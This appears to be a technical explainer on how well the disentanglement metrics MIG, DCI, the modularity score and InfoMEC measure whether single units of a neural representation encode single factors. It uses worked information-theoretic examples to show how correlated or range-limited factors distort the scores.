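# Measuring whether single units encode single factors when the factors are correlated

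## Factors, units and what it means for a unit to be modular

A neural network turns each input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers on the way to its output. This list is the network's representation of the input, and each number is the activity of one unit, which may be a neuron or one dimension of a learned code. A factor is an underlying variable of the data whose value the researcher knows for every example, such as the angle from which a camera sees a teapot, the colour of a fruit, or the position of a mouse in a room. Machine-learning researchers call a representation disentangled when it represents the factors separately, ideally with each unit encoding only one factor. Neuroscientists also study whether single neurons encode single variables, and have recorded some neurons that respond to one variable and others that respond to mixtures.

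The reasons for wanting such units are mostly practical. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of the field's metrics, list better predictions on later tasks, less need for training data, easier interpretation and fairer decisions. For example, if only one unit encodes a person's gender, a designer can leave that unit out. A more recent hope is that a capability held in its own units could be deleted. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling a small set of attention heads, components of a language model, removes chosen capabilities, but it does this to locate the capabilities and does not propose it as a removal method. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) trains a model so that chosen knowledge collects in a subset of parameters fixed in advance.

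### Three properties of a code

Two groups independently proposed nearly the same three criteria under different names. *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings with the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls them modularity, compactness and explicitness. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) calls them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which give the DCI score its name.

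A representation is modular if each unit depends on at most one factor. It is compact if only one unit carries each factor. It is explicit if someone can read each factor's value from the whole representation.

Ridgeway and Mozer drew sixteen small codes to show that a code can have some of the properties without the others. Two units and two factors, A and B, are enough to show this. For now, let A and B be independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

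| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, flipped at random one time in ten | A, flipped separately one time in ten | yes | no | no |
| A + B | always 0 | no | yes | no |
| A + B | A − B | no | no | yes |

In the top row, the code is modular because neither unit depends on B, but A is spread over two units and can be recovered only with errors, and B is not encoded at all. In the middle row, each factor is encoded by only one unit, but it is the same unit for both, so an activity of 1 does not show which of the two factors is 1. In the bottom row, both units mix both factors, but no information is lost, since half the sum of the two units gives A and half their difference gives B.

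Compactness is the contested one of the three properties. Ridgeway and Mozer leave it out of their definition of disentanglement, using an angle as their example. If a single unit encodes orientation from 0 to 360 degrees, its activity jumps where the circle closes, so two nearly identical orientations can get very different activities. A pair of units encoding the sine and cosine has no such jump and is still modular.

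Explicitness has a stricter and a looser definition. Ridgeway and Mozer want a simple readout, typically a linear one, to recover the factor. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, ask only that the representation keep all the information the input holds about the factor, however hard it is to extract. Suppose one unit copies A and the other is 1 exactly when A and B differ. This code meets the looser definition for B because the two activities together determine B, but it would score lower on the stricter one because thresholding a weighted sum of the activities cannot recover B.

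### Entropy and mutual information

Most attempts to put a number on modularity start from information theory. The entropy of a factor, H(s), is the average uncertainty about its value, in bits, before anyone looks at a unit. A fair coin has 1 bit, a variable with four equally likely values has 2 bits, and a constant has none. For a variable with two values, one of which has probability x, MacKay (2003) gives the binary entropy function:

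H₂(x) = x log₂(1/x) + (1 − x) log₂(1/(1 − x))

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten therefore has 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits of uncertainty, a little under half that of a fair coin.

Mutual information, I(z;s), is the number of bits of uncertainty about factor s that disappear once one knows the activity of unit z. Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, use it in the form

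I(z;s) = H(s) − H(s given z).

A unit that copies a fair binary factor exactly has 1 bit of mutual information with it. If the copy is flipped at random one time in ten, as in the units in the top row of the table above, 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the factor remain, so the mutual information is 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, detects nonlinear relations as readily as linear ones, and is zero only when the two variables are independent.

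Conditional mutual information, I(z;s|t), is the number of bits that z adds about s for someone who already knows t:

I(z;s|t) = H(s given t) − H(s given z and t)

If z and t are both exact copies of a fair coin flip s, then I(z;s) is 1 bit and I(z;s|t) is 0, because t already determines s.

### Two factors that usually agree

Real factors are rarely independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit type and colour, which are different concepts even though one strongly predicts the other. The simplest case of correlated factors has two fair binary factors, A and B, that agree with probability 0.9.

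| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| A = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each factor on its own is still equally likely to take either value, so it has 1 bit of entropy. B matches A nine times in ten, so knowing A leaves H₂(0.1) = 0.469 bits of uncertainty about B, and I(A;B) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* introduces noisy channels with an equivalent example, a faulty disk drive that corrupts one bit in ten. In that example, A would be the bit written and B the bit read back.

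Suppose a unit copies A exactly. If B changes while A is held fixed, the unit's activity stays the same, so by any ordinary standard the unit does not encode B. But the unit carries 0.531 bits of information about B, because A does.

"Modular" therefore has two meanings, and this unit satisfies only one of them, because it depends on one factor but is informative about two. The difference doesn't matter when the factors are independent, since a unit that depends on A alone then carries no information about B, and the early definitions switch between the two wordings. Ridgeway and Mozer write that each dimension conveys information about at most one factor, and conclude that the dimensions for one factor are invariant to the others. They measured modularity on datasets with statistically independent factors. Hsu and colleagues, also assuming independent factors, call a code perfectly modular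 when each unit is informative about only one factor. Several of the same researchers changed the wording when they turned to correlated data. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, require that a neuron be "functionally dependent on at most one source". But *GDLAM* (2026), which proposes a model for training robots, still defines modularity by whether a unit is informative about at most one factor.

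Almudévar and Ortega make the strongest form of the objection. If two factors share information, a unit that is fully informative about one must carry some information about the other, so under the informational definition no unit could be both modular and a faithful copy of its factor. For example, a unit that perfectly encodes the shape of a banana also carries evidence that the object is yellow. They instead require that a unit add no information about the other factors once its own factor is known. The copy of A meets this requirement because I(z;B|A) = 0.

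The numbers for three different units, all on the two-factor example, show what conditioning changes.

| Unit | Bits about A | Bits about B | Bits about A, B known | Bits about B, A known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copies A | 1.000 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| A + B | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 1 when A and B differ | 0 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The bottom row shows the opposite failure. That unit depends on both factors, but its activity alone gives no information about either, because a disagreement is equally likely whichever value A has. The first two entries would still be zero if A and B were independent fair coins. Independence therefore guarantees only half of the equivalence, that a unit that depends on one factor is informative about no other. The other half can fail when a unit responds to an interaction between factors, as this one does. In the conditional columns, an entry is zero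 only where the unit ignores the factor. However, conditioning also lowers the top row's information about A from 1 bit to 0.469, even though that unit is a copy of A, because the other 0.531 bits were available from B.

All of this assumes that the list of factors is complete. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal tracking three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit of the trained network encoded one object. They then analysed the same units as if they knew of only two objects. Units encoding the third object now looked like mixtures of the first two, because the analysis could not condition on the third object's position.

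### Correlation and joint range

Two factors are correlated, in the loose sense used here, when knowing one changes the odds on the other. A separate matter is which combinations occur at all. That set is the joint range of the factors, also called their support, and factors are range-independent when every combination of their values occurs, even if some are rare. The two-factor example is correlated and range-independent. Two further tables differ from each other by a single percentage point:

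A rare cell:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| A = 1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |

An empty cell:

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A = 1 | 0 | 0.45 |

The dataset with the rare cell and the one with the empty cell have similar mutual information between A and B, at 0.575 and 0.617 bits, but they differ in what they can reveal about a unit. Compare a unit that copies A with a unit that is active only when A and B are both 1. Their activity differs only when A is 1 and B is 0. In the dataset with the rare cell, one example in a hundred distinguishes them. In the dataset with the empty cell, no example does, so no amount of data can show whether the unit depends on B.

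An empty cell does not require a strong correlation either. If the three remaining cells each have probability one third, A and B share only 0.252 bits of information, less than half of what they share in the two-factor example, where no cell is empty.

Joint range also appears to affect which codes networks learn. Dorrell and colleagues study networks whose activity cannot fall below zero and which are penalized for the energy their activity uses. A unit that mixes two factors needs a baseline high enough to keep its activity non-negative at the lowest combination that occurs. Suppose the factors are uncorrelated and each goes down to −1. If both reach −1 together, a unit that adds them needs a baseline of 2, with an energy penalty of 2² = 4, while two separate units need a baseline of 1 each, with a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If that corner of the data is missing, so that the sum never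 falls below, say, −1.2, the mixed unit's penalty drops to 1.44, which is less than that of the two separate units. In this argument, whether modular or mixed coding is more efficient depends on whether the extreme combinations occur, not on how often they do.

Dorrell and colleagues apply this to a puzzle from neuroscience about grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves about. In a 2019 experiment with rewards by Butler and colleagues, these cells kept a purely spatial code, but in another that year by Boccara and colleagues, they became mixed with reward. Reward and position were correlated in both. But Butler's animals also spent periods foraging for randomly placed rewards, so every pairing of reward and position could occur, while Boccara's team fixed the possible reward sites for the day. When Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on a mixture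 of rooms with fixed rewards and rooms with random rewards, the units stayed modular as the share of fixed rooms rose, and became mixed only when every room was fixed. The switch is this sharp partly because the theory assumes that the network reproduces its factors perfectly. When the network could trade accuracy against energy, it ignored very improbable combinations, so a rare enough combination had the same effect as one that never occurred.

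Gaps like this appear even in data built to be clean. Eastwood and Williams rendered 200,000 images of a teapot with five independently sampled factors. They then removed certain combinations of factor values, leaving 178,635 images, so that they could test their models on unseen combinations.

In other data, some combinations of factors are missing because some factors determine others. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, describe an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. A thermostat that ties temperature to current would only correlate them, whereas Ohm's law fixes the voltage once current and resistance are given, and the temperature determines the resistance. The four factors therefore have only two degrees of freedom, and nearly all combinations of their values never occur. In recordings from such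 a circuit, a unit that tracks resistance and a unit that tracks temperature have the same activity up to a change of scale.

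## Computing the standard scores

Most of the common scores start from a table with a row for each unit and a column for each factor. Each cell gives how closely that unit and factor are related. When this is measured by mutual information, the table is called the information matrix. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes the usual next step as computing the normalised gap between the largest and second-largest entries, along either the rows or the columns.

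The rows of the matrix are used to score modularity, and the columns are used to score compactness. Each row shows which factors one unit is informative about, so a modular unit has a single large entry in its row. A factor is coded compactly when only one unit is informative about it, which leaves a single large entry in the factor's column. Explicitness needs a different calculation because it concerns what someone can read from all the units together.

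| Set of scores | Modularity | Compactness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | none | MIG | none |
| DCI | disentanglement (DCI-D) | completeness | informativeness |
| Modularity–explicitness | modularity score | none | explicitness score |
| InfoMEC | InfoM | InfoC | InfoE |

The worked examples keep to independent factors, so A and B are again two separate fair coins.

### The mutual information gap

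Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap because earlier scores relied on training a classifier, and its settings affected the result. To compute MIG, one takes each factor in turn, finds the two units with the most information about it, and subtracts the smaller amount from the larger. Dividing by the factor's entropy, which is the most that any unit could know about it, puts the gap between 0 and 1. MIG is the average over all K factors:

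MIG = (1/K) Σₛ [I(z₁;s) − I(z₂;s)] / H(s)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the most and second most informative units about factor s, and they can be different units for different factors.

Chen and colleagues considered averaging the largest entries without subtracting anything. They added the subtraction to guard against redundancy, where a second unit repeats what the first encodes, and against rotated codes, where every unit mixes several factors. The pair A + B and A − B is a rotated code. Each unit carries 0.5 bits about each factor, so both gaps are 0 and MIG is 0.

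However, the subtraction doesn't detect every mixed unit. Let unit 1 be A + 2B, which takes the values 0 to 3 and so identifies both coins exactly, and let unit 2 be constant.

| | Bits about A | Bits about B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: A + 2B | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2: constant | 0 | 0 |

MIG = ½ × [(1 − 0)/1 + (1 − 0)/1] = 1

This code gets a perfect score even though its only informative unit encodes every factor. The gap compares entries within a column, and each column here has only one informative unit. Mixing lowers MIG only when it also spreads each factor over several units, as the rotated code does. MIG therefore measures compactness, which is whether each factor is encoded by a single unit, and not whether each unit encodes a single factor. Hsu and colleagues point out that the original paper does not mention this distinction.

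*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports MIG for several variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress each input into a few units and then reconstruct the input from them. For each input, a VAE computes a mean and a variance for each unit, then samples the unit's activity from the distribution they define. The paper computes MIG on both the means and the sampled activities, and finds it lower on the samples because of the added noise. A published MIG value for a VAE is hard to interpret without knowing whether it was computed on means or samples.

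### DCI

Eastwood and Williams fill the table with the importance of each unit to a trained predictor, instead of with mutual information. Their disentanglement score, DCI-D, takes five steps:

1. For each factor, train a regressor to predict it from all the units together.
2. Record Rᵢⱼ, how heavily the regressor for factor j relies on unit i.
3. Divide each row by its sum. The resulting shares Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 for each unit.
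4. Score each unit by the entropy of its shares, Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base K.
5. Average the Dᵢ, weighting each unit by its share of all the importance in the table.

With base K, the entropy reaches 1 when a unit matters equally for all K factors, so Dᵢ ranges from 0 for such a unit to 1 for a unit that matters for only one factor. The weights in the last step keep nearly inactive units from affecting the result. Completeness applies the same entropy calculation to the columns, with the number of units as the base. For the code with A + 2B and a constant, a random forest relies on unit 1 for both factors, so DCI-D is 0 and completeness is 1.

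Informativeness is the regressor's prediction error, so lower is better, but researchers often reverse the scale so that higher scores are better. Carbonneau and colleagues, for example, report 1 − 6 × the mean squared error for factors scaled between 0 and 1. They multiply by 6 because two unrelated uniform variables on that range have a mean squared difference of 1/6.

The choice of regressor makes a large difference. Eastwood and Williams tried a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and took the size of each weight as the importance. They also tried a random forest, an average over many decision trees, and took the share of splits that use a unit as that unit's importance. On their teapot images they compared principal component analysis (PCA), a classical linear method, with two VAEs and with InfoGAN, an image generator trained so that some of its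 inputs can be recovered from its images.

| Code | DCI-D, lasso | DCI-D, forest | Error, lasso | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The PCA code is the same in both columns, but its DCI-D rises from 0.29 to 0.50. The models' ranking can also change. InfoGAN has the lowest error of the three neural networks with the lasso but the highest with the forest, probably because more of the VAEs' information is in a form that a linear model can't use.

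### The modularity and explicitness scores

Ridgeway and Mozer go back to the information matrix. They compare each row with an ideal version of itself, in which the largest entry stays and all others are 0. If mᵢⱼ is the information of unit i about factor j, and θᵢ is the largest entry in the row, the unit's score is

1 − Σ mᵢⱼ² / [(K − 1) θᵢ²]

where the sum runs over every factor except the unit's best one. The modularity score of the code is the plain average over units. A + 2B gets 1 − 1/1 = 0. The constant unit has no score, because its largest entry is 0 and the formula divides by it.

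Ridgeway and Mozer note that this average does not show whether the code covers every factor, since a hundred units that all copy A would get a perfect 1. They therefore pair it with an explicitness score. For each value of each factor, they train a logistic regression on the whole code to distinguish that value from the others, and record the area under its ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random example with the value above a random example without it, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The explicitness score is the mean AUC over all factors and values.

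In their own experiment on images of video-game characters, raising β in a β-VAE improved modularity but worsened explicitness. The β setting controls how strongly training constrains the code. A single combined score could have hidden this trade-off.

### InfoM, InfoC and InfoE

Hsu and colleagues designed their three scores, together called InfoMEC, to replace DCI. They first divide each entry of the information matrix by the entropy of its factor, so that a 1 means the unit determines the factor completely. They then drop inactive units, those whose activity has little or no range. InfoM is based on the share of each unit's information that concerns its favourite factor:

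InfoM = (r − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

where r is the average, over units, of the largest entry in the row divided by the row's sum. The share can't fall below 1/K, so the rescaling makes the score start at 0. InfoC repeats the calculation down the columns, with the number of active units in place of K.

For A + 2B, the share is one half, so InfoM is (½ − ½)/½ = 0. InfoC is undefined for this code under the strict definition, because removing the constant unit leaves only one unit and the formula becomes 0/0. Keeping the constant unit gives an InfoC of 1, in line with MIG and completeness.

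Hsu and colleagues prefer a share to a gap because a gap uses only the two largest entries. Suppose a unit carries 1 bit of information about one binary factor and 0.3 bits about a second. Its gap is 0.7 whether it carries no information about eight other factors or 0.3 bits about each of them.

InfoE measures how much of the uncertainty about a factor a simple predictor can remove:

InfoE = (1/K) Σₛ [L(s) − L(s given z)] / L(s)

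Here L(s) is the lowest average log loss that a chosen class of predictors can reach without the code as input, and L(s given z) is the lowest with it. Log loss is a standard penalty for poor predictions. Hsu and colleagues choose linear models, so for a continuous factor the fraction is R², the proportion of variance explained.

The three explicitness scores can differ widely on one code. In the earlier code, where one unit copies A and the other is 1 exactly when A and B differ, B has no linear readout, so InfoE is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The explicitness score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, because guessing B gives an AUC of 0.5. A random forest with deep enough trees can predict both factors, which brings the DCI error close to zero.

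### Why the same unit gets three different scores

Now take ten factors with the same entropy, and a unit that is equally informative about two of them and ignores the other eight. Assume that the DCI regressors rely on the unit in proportion to its information. The three modularity measures come to:

- modularity score: 1 − 1/9 = 0.889
- DCI-D: 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.699
- InfoM: (0.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.444

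All three formulas give 1 to a unit that encodes one factor and 0 to a unit that encodes all ten equally, but they score units between these extremes differently.

| Factors encoded equally, out of ten | Modularity score | DCI-D | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.699 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.523 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 0.556 | 0.301 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The modularity score divides the unwanted information by the number of other factors, here nine, so each unwanted factor lowers the score by one ninth. DCI-D falls with the logarithm of the number of factors the unit encodes, so adding a second factor lowers it more than adding a third. InfoM depends on the share of the total information that comes from the factor the unit encodes most strongly. Adding a second factor cuts that share from all to half, which removes most of the score.

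The scores also depend on how many factors the researcher lists. If the same two-factor unit comes from a dataset with a hundred factors, its modularity score rises to 0.990 and its DCI-D to 0.849, although the unit is no purer. InfoM rises only to 0.495, and for an even split it can never pass 0.5. With two factors, all three scores are 0. A DCI-D of 0.7 can therefore describe quite different units in different datasets.

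Two further features of the modularity score push it upwards. First, it squares the entries, so a small amount of information about other factors barely lowers it. If a unit has 1 bit about one factor and 0.3 bits about one other, out of ten binary factors, its modularity score is 0.99, against 0.77 for DCI-D and 0.74 for InfoM. Second, Ridgeway and Mozer use plain bits, without dividing by the factor's entropy. Suppose there are two factors, one with sixteen equally likely values and one with two, and a unit encodes both perfectly. Its entries are 4 bits and 1 bit, so its modularity score is 1 − 1/16 = 0.94. After division by the entropies, both entries are 1 and InfoM is 0.

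### How far the scores agree on trained networks

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest comparison. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six varieties of VAE, six settings for each, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets. They gave each model six scores, which included MIG, DCI-D, the modularity score and SAP. SAP is a gap like MIG, but it uses the accuracy of predicting a factor from a single unit.

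The remaining two scores, BetaVAE and FactorVAE, use interventions. The researcher generates batches of images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and a simple classifier predicts the fixed factor from how much each unit varies.

The rankings from all the scores except the modularity score were strongly correlated on dSprites, a dataset of simple two-dimensional shapes, and on two of its variants, one with coloured shapes and one with backgrounds cut from Munch's *The Scream*. The correlations were mild on the other four datasets. BetaVAE and FactorVAE were especially closely correlated, as were MIG and DCI-D.

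MIG and DCI-D agree even though MIG measures compactness and DCI-D measures modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues suggest that the size of the code could explain such correlations. If a code has exactly as many units as factors and represents every factor, perfect modularity implies perfect compactness, because no unit is left to hold a second copy of a factor. Locatello and colleagues gave every model ten units, only a few more than most of these datasets have factors. The scores' agreement on these models does not show that they would agree on a network with thousands of neurons.

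Another result from the same study indicates how useful the agreement is in practice. Locatello and colleagues used one score to pick the best training settings, then compared a model trained with those settings to a randomly chosen model. When they judged both models by the same score on the same dataset, the model with the picked settings did at least as well 80.7 percent of the time. When they used a different score on the same dataset, this fell to 62.6 percent. Chance would give roughly 50 percent, so most of the benefit of choosing by one score disappeared under another.

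Carbonneau and colleagues (2022) ran a smaller test of the same question. They trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code size on two datasets, one of cars and one of toys, and ranked the resulting models by each score. Many of the rankings correlated weakly, and some correlated negatively. Choosing a model by a different score would therefore have led to a different model, even where both scores aim at the same property. The code sizes ranged from 2 to 64 units, which may have weakened the link between modularity and compactness.

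InfoMEC and DCI, which are meant to measure the same three properties, agree better. Across the models that Hsu and colleagues trained, the rank correlation between the two metrics' scores was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. The scores still differ considerably in size. A plain autoencoder averaged 0.40 on InfoM and 0.12 on DCI-D, so a cut-off chosen for one does not work for the other.

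The two sets of scores can even rank methods in opposite orders on compactness. β-TCVAE, the training method that Chen and colleagues introduced together with MIG, averaged 0.59 on InfoC, while Hsu and colleagues' own method averaged 0.50. On DCI completeness, β-TCVAE scored 0.27 and theirs scored 0.47. Hsu and colleagues favor InfoC, arguing that β-TCVAE in effect trains for compactness and should score higher. That is reasonable, but nobody knew the true compactness of either code.

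### Codes built to break the scores

Correlations between scores can't show which score is right when they disagree, so two groups constructed codes with known properties. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) tested whether each of five scores is high for every code that has the property in question and low for every code that lacks it. Only MIG passed both tests, as a measure of compactness.

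The intervention scores failed badly. In one example, each of three units is a weighted sum of all three factors, with weights between 0.4 and 0.6, yet the FactorVAE score is a perfect 1. This score depends only on which unit's variance drops most when a factor is fixed. Fixing the first factor cuts the variance of unit 1 by 38 percent and that of the other two units by 24 percent, so unit 1 always has the largest drop, even though it encodes all three factors.

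The two counterexamples for DCI-D are more debatable. In the first, there are eleven factors and eleven units, and each unit puts 0.8 of its importance on its own factor and 0.02 on each of the ten others. DCI-D is only 0.6, which Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider too low for a nearly clean code. With the same numbers, the InfoM formula gives 0.78 and the modularity formula gives 0.999. If the remaining 0.2 all went to a single other factor, DCI-D would rise to 0.79 and InfoM would still be 0.78. DCI-D changes because it uses entropy, which is higher when the 0.2 is spread over many factors than when it is concentrated on one. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the researcher is more concerned about a unit slightly entangled with every factor or one clearly entangled with a single other factor.

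In the second counterexample, one unit has importance 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second. The other unit has importance 0.01 for the first and 0.09 for the second. The code barely captures the second factor, but DCI-D is still 0.957 because the weak unit, which scores 0.53, has only a tenth of the strong unit's weight. DCI reports informativeness separately for this reason, and a large prediction error for the second factor would reveal the problem. The example also needs a regressor like the lasso. In a random forest, the importances for each factor are shares of the branchings and add up to 1, so a factor can't have a total importance of only 0.09.

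Sepliarskaia and colleagues proposed a replacement, 3CharM. It finds the cleanest unit for each factor, takes the difference between that unit's two largest entries, and adds up these differences. Extra copies of a factor don't lower the score, since only the cleanest copy counts.

Carbonneau and colleagues tested many more scores, including one with the same formula as 3CharM. They defined codes directly as functions of independent factors instead of training networks, so they knew exactly how modular, compact and explicit each code was. One group of codes was perfectly modular but redundant, and each code in it had eight units.

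| Code | MIG | Completeness, lasso | Completeness, forest | DCI-D, forest | Modularity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| four angles, each as sine and cosine | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| four factors, two copies each | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| two factors, four copies each | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

MIG is 0 as soon as a second equal copy exists, so it can't fall further with the third and fourth. With the earlier example, this shows that MIG can be 1 for a completely mixed unit and 0 for a perfectly modular code. The lasso has the opposite problem of making the redundant code look compact, because it needs only one copy to predict the factor and its penalty removes the weights on the others. Of the three, only the random forest gives different scores for two copies and four. InfoC would too, since its formula gives 0.43 for two and 0.14 for four.

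Another test replaced the code with pure noise. The lasso version of DCI still scored above 0.3 on both modularity and compactness, because the penalty zeroed most of the weights and left a few isolated ones that resembled real one-to-one relations. The modularity score was also too high. On noise, every estimated entry is a small value produced by sampling error, and the formula divides these values by the largest of them. If the other entries are each half the size of the largest, the score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for a unit that encodes nothing.

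Carbonneau and colleagues also kept a perfect code of eight factors fixed and computed the scores using fewer and fewer of those factors. Outside constructed datasets, some factors are normally missing because nobody can list them all. DCI and MIG stayed high, but the modularity score fell, because a unit that encodes an unlisted factor is uninformative about all the listed ones and still gets full weight in the modularity average.

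### What speaks for each score

MIG is most useful for testing whether each factor is encoded by only one unit. It requires no trained predictor and detects nonlinear relations, but its value depends on how mutual information is estimated. MIG-sup, a variant that Carbonneau and colleagues describe, measures modularity instead by taking the gap along the rows. It gives 0 to a unit that encodes two factors equally, even if the unit encodes none of the others.

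Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice. It separates the three properties, gives partial credit for partial mixing, copes with nonlinear codes and gives little weight to units that encode none of the listed factors. However, the forest was the slowest method they tried, it needs a fair amount of data, and its tree depth must be tuned on held-out examples. A badly tuned forest overfits, which makes a code look more explicit and less modular than it is. Hsu and colleagues add that some earlier work skipped this tuning.

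Ridgeway and Mozer preferred their own modularity score to DCI because it does not need the tuning that DCI does. When a unit encodes all its additional factors as strongly as its main one, 1 minus the score is the fraction of the other factors that it encodes. But Carbonneau and colleagues concluded that the score does not reliably measure modularity, and it tends to be near 1, so a high value is poor evidence that a code is clean. The explicitness score that comes with it is more useful, provided that readers remember that guessing scores 0.5, whereas InfoE starts at 0.

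InfoM is the easiest of the modularity measures to interpret, because it is a rescaled share of information. It needs no forest, and a unit split evenly between two factors can't score above one half, however many factors are listed. Its weakness is the rule for dropping units. Hsu and colleagues drop a unit when its activity hardly varies, so a unit that varies strongly with an unlisted factor stays in the average, even though its row contains only chance values. Carbonneau and colleagues ran their tests before InfoM existed, but judging by its formula, unlisted factors should distort it much as they distort the modularity score. Dropping units that carry little information about the listed factors, or weighting units as DCI does, would reduce the problem.

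## How correlated factors distort the scores

The worked examples of the scores have so far used independent factors. Now suppose that A and B are the two binary factors that agree nine times in ten, and that unit 1 copies A and unit 2 copies B. This code is modular, compact and explicit, so any score of modularity or compactness should be 1.

### A perfect code that looks mixed

As before, a unit that copies one factor has 1 bit about it and 0.531 bits about the other.

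| | Bits about A | Bits about B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1: A | 1 | 0.531 |
| Unit 2: B | 0.531 | 1 |

Three of the scores follow directly from this table:

- MIG: the best unit for A has 1 bit and the second-best has 0.531, so the gap is 0.469. The gap for B is the same, and MIG is 0.469.
- Modularity score: 1 − 0.531²/(1 × 1²) = 1 − 0.282 = 0.718.
- InfoM: the largest entry is 1/1.531 = 0.653 of its row, which rescales to (0.653 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.306.

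If two fair binary factors share I bits of information, the perfect code has a MIG of 1 − I, a modularity score of 1 − I² and an InfoM of (1 − I)/(1 + I). All three fall towards 0 as I approaches 1, although the code stays the same.

| How often A and B agree | Shared bits | MIG | Modularity score | InfoM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.119 | 0.881 | 0.986 | 0.788 |
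| 80% | 0.278 | 0.722 | 0.923 | 0.565 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.306 |
| 99% | 0.919 | 0.081 | 0.155 | 0.042 |

The same squaring that hides mild mixing also makes the modularity score fall slowest at first.

DCI-D is computed from a table of regressor importances, not from the information matrix. The regressor for A takes both units as inputs, but unit 2 adds no information about A because unit 1 already determines it. If the regressor for A relies only on unit 1, and the regressor for B only on unit 2, each row of the importance table has a single non-zero entry and DCI-D is 1, however strongly the factors are correlated.

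Many random forests behave differently because, to make their trees differ, they let each split choose only from a random subset of the units. Suppose that each split may use just one unit, picked at random, and that a unit's importance is the amount by which its splits reduce impurity. Impurity is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of examples with A = 1, and it starts at 0.5. Half the trees split on unit 1 first, which removes all the impurity. The other half split on unit 2 first, which leaves two groups in which 90 percent of the examples have the same value of A. The impurity is then 0.18, so unit 2 has removed 0.32, and unit 1 removes the rest. On average, unit 2 removes 0.16 of the 0.5, which gives it 32 percent of the importance for A. By symmetry, unit 1 has 32 percent of the importance for B, and DCI-D is 1 − H₂(0.32) = 0.10.

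With independent factors, the same forest would give a score of 1, because splitting on the wrong unit would not reduce the impurity. With correlated factors, the perfect code scores either 1 or 0.10, depending on one setting of the forest.

The size of the error also depends on how many of the factors are correlated. If only one pair among ten binary factors agrees nine times in ten, the perfect code still scores close to 1, with a MIG of 0.894, a modularity score of 0.994 and an InfoM of 0.923. If every pair agrees that often, MIG and the modularity score return to 0.469 and 0.718, but InfoM drops to 0.08, because the other nine factors all add to the total of each unit's row and so reduce the share of the factor it encodes.

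### Mixed codes that look clean

Correlation can also raise the score of a mixed code, so a score on correlated data is not always a cautious estimate. In the rotated code from the previous section, unit 1 is A + B and unit 2 is A − B. This code's MIG is 0 when the factors are independent. When the factors usually agree, unit 1 has 0.9 bits of information about each factor. Unit 2 is nearly always 0 and has only 0.1 bits about each, so the gap is 0.8 for both factors.

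| Code | Factors | MIG | Modularity score | InfoM | DCI-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | independent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | agree 90% | 0.469 | 0.718 | 0.306 | 1, if the predictor uses only the right unit |
| A + B and A − B | independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B and A − B | agree 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the correlated data, MIG is higher for the completely mixed code than for the perfect one. Unit 1 doesn't help predict A when A and B disagree, and those are the only cases that distinguish the two factors. One could still defend the 0.8 if the goal is only to predict A on this dataset, because unit 1 predicts A fairly well overall.

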